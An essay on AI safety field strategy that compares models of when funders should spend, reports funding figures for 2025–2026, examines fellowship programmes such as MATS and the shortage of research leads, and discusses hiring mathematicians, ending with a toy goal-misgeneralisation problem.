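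Lifland would go much further. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and the United States to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, since he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

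A commenter in the discussion of the delay explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. If things would go well 80% of the time with that company in front, but only 60% of the time with a rival in front, then stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. The numbers are invented, and a company has an interest in believing them.

By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the American companies all agreed to slow down, they could gain at most about a year before losing that lead. A single five-year block of serial work would need China to slow down too.

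## When funders should spend: two models and the 2026 expansion

Funders can choose when to spend, though almost none can slow AI down. A donor who waits can invest the money and pay for more research in total. But research is useless if it finishes after the systems it was meant to make safe have arrived, and nobody knows when that will be. Two published models derive spending schedules from this trade-off. When AI is about a decade away, the best rate is 5% of capital a year in one model and 25–35% in the other.

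### Michael Dickens's model

Michael Dickens wanted to check with mathematics whether shorter timelines justify faster spending, because people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* works like this:

1. A group of donors starts with a fixed sum. Once a decade they choose how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest.
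2. Advanced AI arrives at an unknown date. The probabilities follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail, so somebody with a median of 30 years can still think 300 years plausible.
3. The amount of research that safety requires is also unknown and follows a curve of the same kind.
4. If the donors have paid for enough research when AI arrives, people survive, and the value of the outcome is the logarithm of the money the donors have left. Otherwise everyone dies and the value is zero.

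The donors choose the schedule that gives the highest total, over all decades t, of

P(AI arrives in decade t) × P(the research bought by then is enough) × log(money left)

The six inputs are the starting capital, the return on investments, and a median and a spread for each of the two unknowns.

If the median date for AI's arrival is about 2050, which Dickens took from expert surveys, the donors spend nothing while AI is very unlikely. Their spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of the median, then falls. If the median is ten years away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AI has not arrived. If the median is 100 years away, they spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

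### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI risk and divides it between research and influence over how people develop AI. With their best guesses for the inputs, it has four parts:

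1. **Money (M)** starts at $4 billion and changes by rM − x − y a year, where x is spending on research and y is spending on influence. The return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.
2. **Research (R)** changes by x^0.3 − 0.03R a year. The second term means that 3% of existing research becomes irrelevant or gets lost every year.
3. **Influence (I)** changes by c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I a year. People who already have influence gain more of it easily, but half of it fades in about 2.8 years. The factor c shrinks as other groups compete for the same attention.
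4. **Preparedness (S)** combines research and influence. The chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of it, 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where S₀ is the level that gives an even chance and l sets the steepness.

The funder works out the chance of success for each date AI might arrive, weights it by the probability of that date, and maximises the total. A discount of 2% a year accounts for the risk of other catastrophes. Money left over after AI arrives has no value.

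The exponent of 0.3 has the same effect as λ, the exponent for the parallelisation penalty. Ten times as much spending in one year produces only about twice as much research, so the funder gets more research by spreading the money over many years.

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, followed by the improvement over spending 4% a year for ever. An easy problem is one where the chance of success would have been 25% if AI had arrived in 2022. The chance is 10% for a medium problem and 4% for a hard one.

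| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5–6.5% (2% better) |

These improvements are relative. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of about 32%, so a 15% improvement is worth about four percentage points. The best schedule was usually 5–15% better than spending only the annual return on the fund. If the problem is hard and AI is far away, the choice of schedule hardly matters.

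The S-shaped curve explains why a hard problem calls for the fastest spending in the first column and the slowest in the last. Research does little good until enough has accumulated to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with eight years has to spend quickly to reach that point, while one with 28 years can let the money grow first.

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to spending as little as five minutes on each. When they later ran a simulation in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain, the best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, close to Dickens's highest figure. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8% a year before the change and 6% after.

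### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap comes from the value each model assigns to leftover money. Dickens's donors want some for the world after AI, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for it. When an earlier draft of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value, the donors spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes spent everything at once. Dickens abandoned that draft because donors who have only one thing to spend on will obviously spend a lot on it.

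The logarithm in Dickens's final version creates a different problem by making the answer depend on the unit of money. If the donors start with 1,000 units and spend half, the value of surviving falls by 10%. If they count the same fund as 10 units, it falls by 30%, so the same spending appears to sacrifice three times as much. Such a model can show that shorter timelines favour faster spending, but the exact rates deserve little trust.

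The models also differ in how they assume money turns into research. Dickens assumed that donors can buy any amount of research instantly, which he acknowledged is unrealistic. An example shows that this assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a fund starts with 100 units, unspent money earns 10% a year, and AI arrives after either 5 or 15 years. A saver spends nothing for ten years and then 30% of the fund each year. A steady spender spends 10% of the fund each year from the start, and a fast spender spends 30%.

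The "slow" columns assume that each year's spending produces an amount of research equal to the square root of that spending, and that the research takes two years to finish. The "instant" columns assume that one unit of money immediately buys one unit of research.

| Schedule | Slow, AI in 5 years | Slow, AI in 15 years | Instant, AI in 5 years | Instant, AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 0 | 29 | 0 | 247 |
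| Steady spender | 13 | 43 | 49 | 140 |
| Fast spender | 18 | 38 | 95 | 128 |

If money becomes research instantly, saving is the best schedule unless the chance of early AI is above about 55%. If research takes time and gets more expensive when rushed, saving is the worst schedule whether AI comes early or late. Fast spending is then better than steady spending if the chance of early AI is above about 49%. Steady spending would be better under Ord's estimate of a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, and fast spending would be better under the AI Futures Project's forecast. But if research takes time and AI arrives in less than two years, none of the schedules produces any finished research before it arrives.

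The money left over also matters to someone who shares Dickens's goals. If AI arrives after five years, the saver still has 161 units, the steady spender 95 and the fast spender 27.

### Objections to the models

Neither model sets a minimum time for research, whereas Soares's serial blocks do. Cook and Corlouer tested a version in which research becomes more expensive as it accumulates, because progress comes to depend on a few problems that few people can solve. The best spending rate went up, as it also did when they assumed that earlier research makes later research easier to divide. They found the first result surprising and left it for future work.

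A rising price differs from a minimum time, however. If a theory takes 25 consecutive years, the funder needs to start a few people on it now and keep them funded throughout. That could take a tiny share of the fund. MIRI's entire 2015 budget was about 0.04% of the $4 billion in Cook and Corlouer's model. A funder could therefore save almost all its money and still start every serial project it knows about.

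Readers also objected to a second model in Cook and Corlouer's appendix, in which the funder has a growing stock of people, skills and trust and can use it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. The funder uses up the stock fastest after the most likely arrival date for AI, which one commenter thought might be a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer's explanation is that waiting makes sense while the stock is growing faster than the probability of AI is falling.

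The result is less odd than it sounds, because the most likely date on a log-normal curve comes well before the median. A curve that starts in 2022 and gives a 50% chance of AI by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040 peaks in about 2024. A funder could start its heaviest spending after that peak and, in most cases, still do so before AI arrives.

The inputs are a more serious weakness. Over half of the wealth behind Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the money in effective altruism had grown by about 6% a year since 2015, not 21%. In their tests, a smaller fund and slower growth each reduced the best spending rate, although with slower growth it was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

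A reviewer who checked the equations thought the approach was right for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. A funder who controls only part of the budget also has to predict what other funders will do, which makes this a much harder game theory problem. Another reader suspected that funders were already supporting everything worth supporting, in which case spending faster would pay for bad projects and give the movement a reputation for waste.

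A commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that Open Philanthropy seemed to spend according to how many good projects it could find, rather than set its savings rate from its timelines. The commenter thought people were scarcer than money. Dickens then adapted the model from money to people. In this version, if the field had 1% of the workers it needed, recruiting increased their number by 20% a year, and AI was likely around 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until then. This agrees with Ord's 2014 advice, but Dickens was not confident of having modelled people correctly.

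### How much funders spend

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, explained that its earlier spending was low partly because it had too few people to assess technical grants, and partly because it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund when it looked for opportunities it had missed.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

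An outside tally from the summer of 2026 puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $400 million. The compiler added up public grants from two of its funds, one of which seems to cover global catastrophic risks in general, so the tally probably includes work that Coefficient left out of its own figure. It also leaves out grants that Coefficient has not published. The same tally gives these estimates for the main funders:

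| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

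The totals are about $535 million and $1.75 billion, with some double counting because funders pass money to one another. Several figures for 2026 are rough. Longview's, for example, is twice what it moved in the first half of the year.

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in March 2026. A billion dollars a year is about 10% of that, or 20% if only half the fortune is for AI safety. Both rates are higher than any in Dickens's final model and fall in the middle of Cook and Corlouer's range. But a commitment can cover several years, so the comparison exaggerates how fast the money reaches researchers. Redwood Research's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million grant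 to the forecasting and data organisation Epoch AI covers three.

### Why Coefficient sped up

Shorter timelines are one reason for the expansion. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks transformative AI may come within a few years, because of rapid progress in capabilities, coding agents, and AI companies' growing revenue. One team now plans specifically for that possibility, while others hedge in case it comes later.

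The more general reason is that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan. Coefficient thinks this makes money received today worth more than money received in two years. Suppose a team of ten can at most double in size each year without becoming disorganised. If a grant arrives in 2026, the team can have 40 people in 2028. If a grant ten times as large arrives in 2028 instead, the team will still have only ten people that year and won't reach 40 until 2030, even if the extra money pays for higher salaries or more computing power.

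Redwood's role in investigating the Hugging Face break-in is a good example. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds its work. No donation made after the break-in could have produced such a team in time. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* argues similarly that the benefits of early grants compound, but it also says that Coefficient's first grants felt highly speculative and that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held the work back. Like Ord's examples, Redwood is also a success identified in hindsight.

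To spend faster, Coefficient shortened its investigations and gave more decisions to the staff who knew most about a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It is also making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These changes save applicants time but give Coefficient fewer chances to catch a bad idea.

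### Money that has not arrived yet

Coefficient also wants the field to be ready for new donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That figure covers all causes. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) modeled how much of the new wealth would be left for AI safety after accounting for shares that people can't yet sell, how fast donors give, and which causes they choose.

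Anthropic went public on November 19. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that these pledges were worth $37.8 billion in total when the company was valued at $380 billion. If the founders still hold the same share, the pledges are now worth about $150 billion on paper.

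Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concluded from the prospect of this wealth that a donation this year is worth more if a lot of money will reach the charity next year. Independence is another reason to give early. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI safety organisations already hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing funding or jobs. If so, donations from people with no stake in an AI company may become more valuable as company money becomes the main source of funding.

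The Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* makes the case for waiting. In it, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who take AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it, then spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. By then, donors could hire AI workers instead of people, so organisations could grow without the years of recruiting that hold them back today.

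In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thought 30–50% was better in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Over about three and a half years, these come to roughly 1.5% and 9–15% a year, a gap similar to the one between Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's.

Carol N's main argument is that other donors own AI stock too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor instead waits and the stock rises tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but others may be giving $1 trillion a year by then, so the donor would provide only 1% of the funding.

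Cotton-Barratt's assumption that an extra dollar is worth 1/r, where r is total funding, leads to the same answer. Waiting multiplies the donor's money by 10 but divides the value of each dollar by 500, so the gift does a fiftieth as much good. Most of the trillion dollars would go to causes other than AI safety, but even if AI safety received only $50 billion a year, 25 times the $2 billion in Carol N's example, the delayed gift would do only 40% as much good. Waiting does more good only if the donor's investments grow faster than the field's funding.

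That calculation assumes that opportunities stay about as good as they are now. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to create many new ones, while Cook and Corlouer assumed nearly the opposite for the last six months or so before AI arrives, when everybody knows it is coming. They guessed that doubling research spending then would increase the amount of research by only about 3.5%, because they expected late research to be highly serial and to depend on a few people inside the leading company. If AI workers can do that research, the guess is far too low. But MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI thinking could speed up.

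The case for waiting also depends on AI shares holding their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. Anthropic's Claude gave a 10% chance, and one commenter would have guessed higher. A crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress, so funders who save could lose their money when they had more time to use it. Another commenter pointed out that money might also be worth less in that case.

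### Reasons for restraint

A donor who gives everything away this year has nothing left for better projects they find later. One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, in which $1 for a donor's favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 for it next year. But $1.40 that the donor can spend on anything next year may be worth as much, because they might find a better project in the meantime. Waiting is then better if the donor expects to earn more than 40% on the money, rather than more than 70%. Others replied that people learn mainly by funding things and seeing what happens.

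It would also be risky to empty a fund by 2027 because of the latest forecasts. In *AI #194*, Zvi advises people to be ready for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029. An organisation that expands on money it cannot count on may have to lay people off just as they become useful. Something similar happened in 2022, when people left their jobs to start AI safety projects and the FTX money disappeared a few months later.

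Grantmaking capacity is a tighter limit for now. In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If they directed the $1.75 billion in the table, each would be responsible for an average of $29–58 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient's staff closed one open call for proposals to free up time to recruit founders for projects that nobody had proposed. Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications does.

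If grantmakers lowered their standards to spend faster, weak projects would take up money and, more importantly, good researchers' time. MacAskill and Davidson also worry that too much money attracts grifters. Coefficient still expects to turn down many proposals, even good ones, and says staff time is the main limit on its work. It sees more promising projects than people to work on them, so part of a larger budget has to go towards increasing the number of people who can do the work.

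## Training programmes and the shortage of research leads

More funding produces more research only if someone can direct the work. Ryan Kidd argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that the field should run many more projects in parallel, that a shortage of research leads prevented this, and that mentorship was the fastest way to produce them. Kidd directs MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

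### Leads and contributors

Kidd wanted more teams partly because the existing ones might not finish in time. He also wanted teams whose approaches would fail for different reasons, since nobody knew which approach was right.

An example illustrates the second reason. Suppose each research programme has a 5% chance of success. If programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten programmes and 92% with fifty. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the programmes share a fatal mistake, and that each has a 10% chance of success if they don't. Each programme still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls to 33%, and adding more programmes can't raise it above 50%.

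Besides a lead, a team needs research contributors, who write the code and run the experiments. Kidd called contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one. He seems to have meant that a project with too few contributors moves slowly, while a field with too few leads can run only a few projects at once. This differs from Soares's sense of "serial", because hiring contributors does speed up the project.

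Contributors are also easier to find than leads. Ordinary machine learning tutors can train them in bootcamps, and Kidd thought they didn't need to share the field's goals as closely as leads did. A lead has to keep deciding which dangers matter and how the project will reduce them. Alignment research gives less feedback on such decisions than most sciences do, and a new kind of AI system can make last year's plan irrelevant.

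Kidd's evidence was a handful of cases. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. MIRI had a long hiring freeze, but took on five people as soon as one suitable lead joined.

Soares had noticed that leads rarely speed each other up, because people with enough vision to direct research nearly always pursue a new direction. He had tried several ways of getting them to lead research in the same direction, without success. He guessed that helpers could make one lead perhaps twice as fast. New leads serve Kidd's purposes by adding variety, but they do not shorten Soares's serial blocks.

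### How MATS trains researchers

MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its next cohort, which starts in January 2027, will spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month, provide housing and meals, and cover up to $16,000 a month in computing costs for technical projects.

Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. Mentors differ in how often they meet fellows and how much direction they give. A research manager checks in regularly, comments on plans and helps when a project stalls. Fellows have usually written a research plan and later presented a poster. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months and largely direct their own work.

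Kidd thought mentors helped people progress faster because much of what mentors know is not written down, and because they can quickly point out predictable mistakes. He advised fellows to "download, but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem and then look for faults in that view, rather than adopt the mentor's opinions. He reported that MATS fellows had published useful criticisms of several of their mentors' research programmes.

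Marius Hobbhahn's career shows that a programme like this can turn a well-trained person into a research lead, which is much quicker than producing one from scratch. Asya Bergal recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that somebody handed him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to study machine learning, started safety research in 2022 with a personal grant, and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that nobody was testing models for deception, so he founded Apollo Research to do it. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, but he had been preparing for about eight years before he joined.

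### Where the alumni go

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. The number of founders is the closest measure of new research leads in these figures, though it misses leads who work in organisations that other people founded. Ten per cent of 500 alumni is 50 founders in a little over four years, or about 12 a year.

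In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Most alumni who had published thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. The least helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience, so a programme cannot expand simply by giving each mentor more fellows.

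In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He found that about 80% were still in AI safety, though he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. Another 11% had done a second fellowship, which he thought inefficient. For someone changing careers, though, two fellowships may just mean six months of training instead of three.

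Neither source shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. They had applied to a competitive programme because they wanted this career, and the most successful alumni are probably the most likely to answer a survey or advertise their fellowship. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and asked how it had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, from 32 people, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Fellowships therefore partly help employers choose among people who may already be good enough.

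Some alumni also go on to make AI more capable, including 1.4% in the 2024 survey. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. One defence of the programmes is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sends 500 people to each field improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Soares would reject this defence, as he did when researchers used it for work that speeds up both safety and capabilities.

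### Many graduates and few supervisors

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year, according to an estimate from spring 2026. Even so, many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS made offers to about 120 of the 2,200 applicants for its summer programme, or roughly 5%.

These are large numbers for such a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, with the technical side growing by 21% a year, or about 130 workers. If 80% of this year's fellows stayed, they would add at least 1,600 people, more than the total count for 2025. That count is probably too low, since it leaves out people who work on safety at universities and other places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Even so, the 80% is unlikely to apply to every programme.

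In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about why organisations were not hiring more people. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, governments and funders, and most questions concerned technical work. A major constraint was the shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations with money to spend still hired only people who needed almost no supervision.

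This caution makes references very important, because an organisation with no time to train people must avoid hiring the wrong person. Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate or a recommendation from a colleague they knew. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently or had only done well under close supervision.

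AI tools are making the shortage worse. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice and correct an AI agent's bad program design, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite the program later. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Yet most organisations still mainly want people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. An organisation usually needs only one person with a new research direction, so the job market gives fellows little reason to become leads, even if the field needs leads more.

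MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the interviewees, and it benefits if people believe that training is the bottleneck. Some larger organisations, however, had enough supervisors for more staff but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

### How fast the number of leads can grow

A simple calculation shows what limited supervision does to growth. Suppose the field has 100 leads, each can supervise four people, and it takes three years to become a lead. These figures are illustrative. The result depends mostly on how many of the 400 trainees eventually become leads:

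| Trainees who become leads | Leads now | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 71% |
| 1 in 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 12% |

The last row uses roughly the proportion of MATS alumni who have founded something. To keep up with 21% annual growth in technical staff, about a fifth of trainees would have to become leads. The table also assumes that no leads leave. If 5% left each year, growth in the last row would fall from 12% to about 8%.

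Four trainees per lead may be too many for people who also do their own research. MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 summer fellows. But good research managers don't have to be great researchers, so hiring more managers could let each lead supervise more people.

Supervision also takes time away from research. If it takes up half of every lead's time for three years, the field loses 150 years of its leads' own work. Forty new leads would need almost four years to make up for that, and 100 would need 18 months. The field would therefore recover the lost time between four and a half and seven years after training starts, not counting any useful work the trainees do in the meantime.

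Somebody who starts three years of training now will finish at the end of 2029, too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader who expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028 would already give less priority to the early stages of training. Another replied that most people in AI safety have their impact through work other than research, and that AI models can help newcomers learn faster. The first point is little help to anyone who needs research leads. The second would matter a lot if AI models cut the training from three years to one, but the interviews suggest that people need judgement before they can use these tools well.

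Bergal, who works on building the field at Coefficient Giving, still thinks many people whom AI safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting training and recruitment projects. Her argument is essentially Ord's about growth, and she adds evidence that such projects influence people's careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team funded as one of the four main influences on their careers. Her team ran the survey and found some respondents through such organisations, so the figure is probably too high. It also concerns what drew people into the field, which is a different problem from turning them into research leads.

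### Whether more people would help

Kat Woods, of the nonprofit Nonlinear, argued for a much larger field when only about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Many of them despaired at their slow progress, but Woods thought that pace was about what should be expected from so few people. Important discoveries have usually taken thousands of scientists, most of whom never make a breakthrough. More researchers would try more approaches, and one of them might be only a year from the crucial idea. Woods suggested that the problem might need tens of thousands of people for several decades.

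One commenter replied that companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it and support them well, and almost never assign 10,000 people. Many of the researchers most likely to make progress were already busy dealing with newcomers, and some complained that their surroundings had become worse for thinking. The commenter feared that a field of 10,000 would pursue whatever was easy to measure, as he thought psychologists had done with statistical significance. Large groups also tend to conform. During the Covid pandemic, for example, no country tested vaccines early on by deliberately infecting volunteers, although far more researchers and governments could have tried it than in any earlier pandemic.

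Woods answered that the 10,000 would work in hundreds of organisations, and that it would be surprising if 150 happened to be the ideal number, but agreed that the field could not yet make good use of so many people. The remaining disagreement is about whether a growing field can keep producing new directions. The commenter thought that years of growth had brought many new research groups but almost no new research programmes. Apollo is one example against this view, since its founder chose a problem because he thought nobody was working on it. The complaints about newcomers are second-hand, but they fit what employers later told MATS about supervision.

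Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, tried to estimate how many researchers the field needs. He assumed that aligning AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, about 810,000 person-years, and that researchers would have three years in which AI made each of them 30 times as productive. Those assumptions imply a need for 9,000 researchers. Growing at 21% a year, the technical field would take about 14 years to go from 600 researchers to 9,000.

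Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that some of the forecasts behind the calculation were inconsistent with each other and that the Apollo programme was a strange measure of the work required. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment will probably take less effort than Apollo and that researchers have already done 10–20% of it. Garrett Baker made the more basic objection that the calculation has no term for serial work, so it will always make the field seem to have too few people. Baker thought that if serial work is the real constraint, the field should accept slower growth to attract people who are better at it.

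Total headcount is an especially poor guide to foundational research. According to *PSA*, little of the AI safety community's work is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI, though people often assume that a large share of the community works on alignment. In the 2025 count, organisations devoted to agent foundations or other theory had about 12 of the 620 technical staff. If all 12 were leads with four trainees each, and a quarter of the trainees became leads after three years, these organisations would have 24 leads at the end of 2029.

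## Asking universities and mathematicians to do the work

Training a research lead takes years, but universities already employ thousands of people who choose their own problems and supervise others. Around 2021 and 2022, people who worried about AI often suggested hiring the best of them. Their usual example was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

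### The proposal to hire Terence Tao

Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, drew on a year of these discussions to propose a plan. He suggested paying each person about $5 million for a year's work, roughly three times what MIRI spent in the whole of 2015. He would have accepted as little as three months and paid as much as $1 billion. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted. Candidates would start with a two-week retreat, and those still interested would take a sabbatical. Their pay would not depend on results.

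When someone suggested this to Yudkowsky, he answered that MIRI would certainly pay Tao to work on the problem if Tao wanted to. But he said his advisers had always told him that you can't pay people of that standing to work on problems that don't interest them, and that experience with university professors had confirmed this. In a passage Colbourn quotes, Yudkowsky added that such people made their names in subjects where it is easy to tell good work from bad. In alignment, he said, they would not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor their funders could tell whether they were making progress.

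The evidence on whether money could recruit mathematicians was mixed. Abhinav Kumar, a high-ranking mathematician, had left academia for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, but all four stayed close to their earlier research. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would need an attractive technical problem before he worked on alignment. In 2022, readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on it, OpenAI made him an offer, and he went there for a year. Colbourn took this as a sign that a serious offer might be enough, though Aaronson had long known about the subject.

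No funder tried even the retreat. Colbourn thought funders were generally wary of what might go wrong, and after FTX collapsed he felt it was a bad time to propose spending so much. By the time he published the plan, he considered a global moratorium more urgent. So Yudkowsky's claim went untested in the case people cared about most.

Others objected that the field had little for Tao to do. MIRI had tried in the early 2010s to divide alignment into problems that mathematicians would enjoy. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread, one commenter thought many of the remaining problems were either badly defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One example is what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. There is no object to study yet, so somebody has to decide by philosophical argument what properties a good answer should have before a mathematician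 can start.

### What outsourcing requires

Someone outside the field can take over a problem only if it makes sense on its own. The off-switch game meets this condition, because a mathematician can prove the theorem without having any opinion about AI risk.

People who give universities or mathematicians a research question need a way to check the answer. They can check a proof, but to judge a new definition of agency they need somebody who has thought hard about alignment, and Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI suggest that such people are rare.

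The researcher must also get something they value. For many academics that is an interesting problem, a paper that colleagues will respect, or a grant that pays for students. A very large salary may matter less to them than any of these.

If the field outsources research, it still has to state the problems. Suppose a research lead needs three months to turn a worry into a good question, and a professor needs a year to answer it. A lead who does nothing else can then keep four professors busy. That is no more people than the lead could supervise in the earlier example about training, although professors are productive immediately rather than after three years of instruction.

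### From a worry to a question

A common worry is that an AI will learn the wrong goal in training and nobody will notice until it is used somewhere new. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians into the field and presents eight open problems, turns this worry into a question that a newcomer could work on.

Levine starts from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to go right rather than to go to the coin.

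In Levine's version, a small network learns to move along a line by copying correct moves. The coin is in a random position in a fraction ε of the training episodes and at the right-hand end in the rest. The problem is to find the probability, over the network's random initial weights, that it follows the rule "move right" in a position where "go to the coin" would give a different move. The answer should be a formula in terms of ε, the size of the network and how positions are encoded as numbers.

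A very simple network shows what an answer could look like. Suppose ε is 0 and the network receives two inputs: the number 1, and either k if the coin is on the right or −k if it is on the left. It multiplies these inputs by weights u and v, respectively, adds the results, and moves right if the total is positive.

1. In training, the coin is always on the right. The total is u + kv, and the correct move is always to the right.
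2. Each training step increases that total by raising u and v in the ratio 1 to k. After long training, u is roughly t and v is roughly kt, where t is large.
3. If the coin is now on the left, the total is u − kv, which is roughly t(1 − k²).

If k is 0.5, the total is 0.75t, so the network moves right, away from the coin. If k is 2, the total is −3t, so it goes to the coin. Both networks made perfect moves throughout the later part of training. They differ only in the size of the number somebody chose to represent the coin. The starting weights matter only if k is exactly 1.

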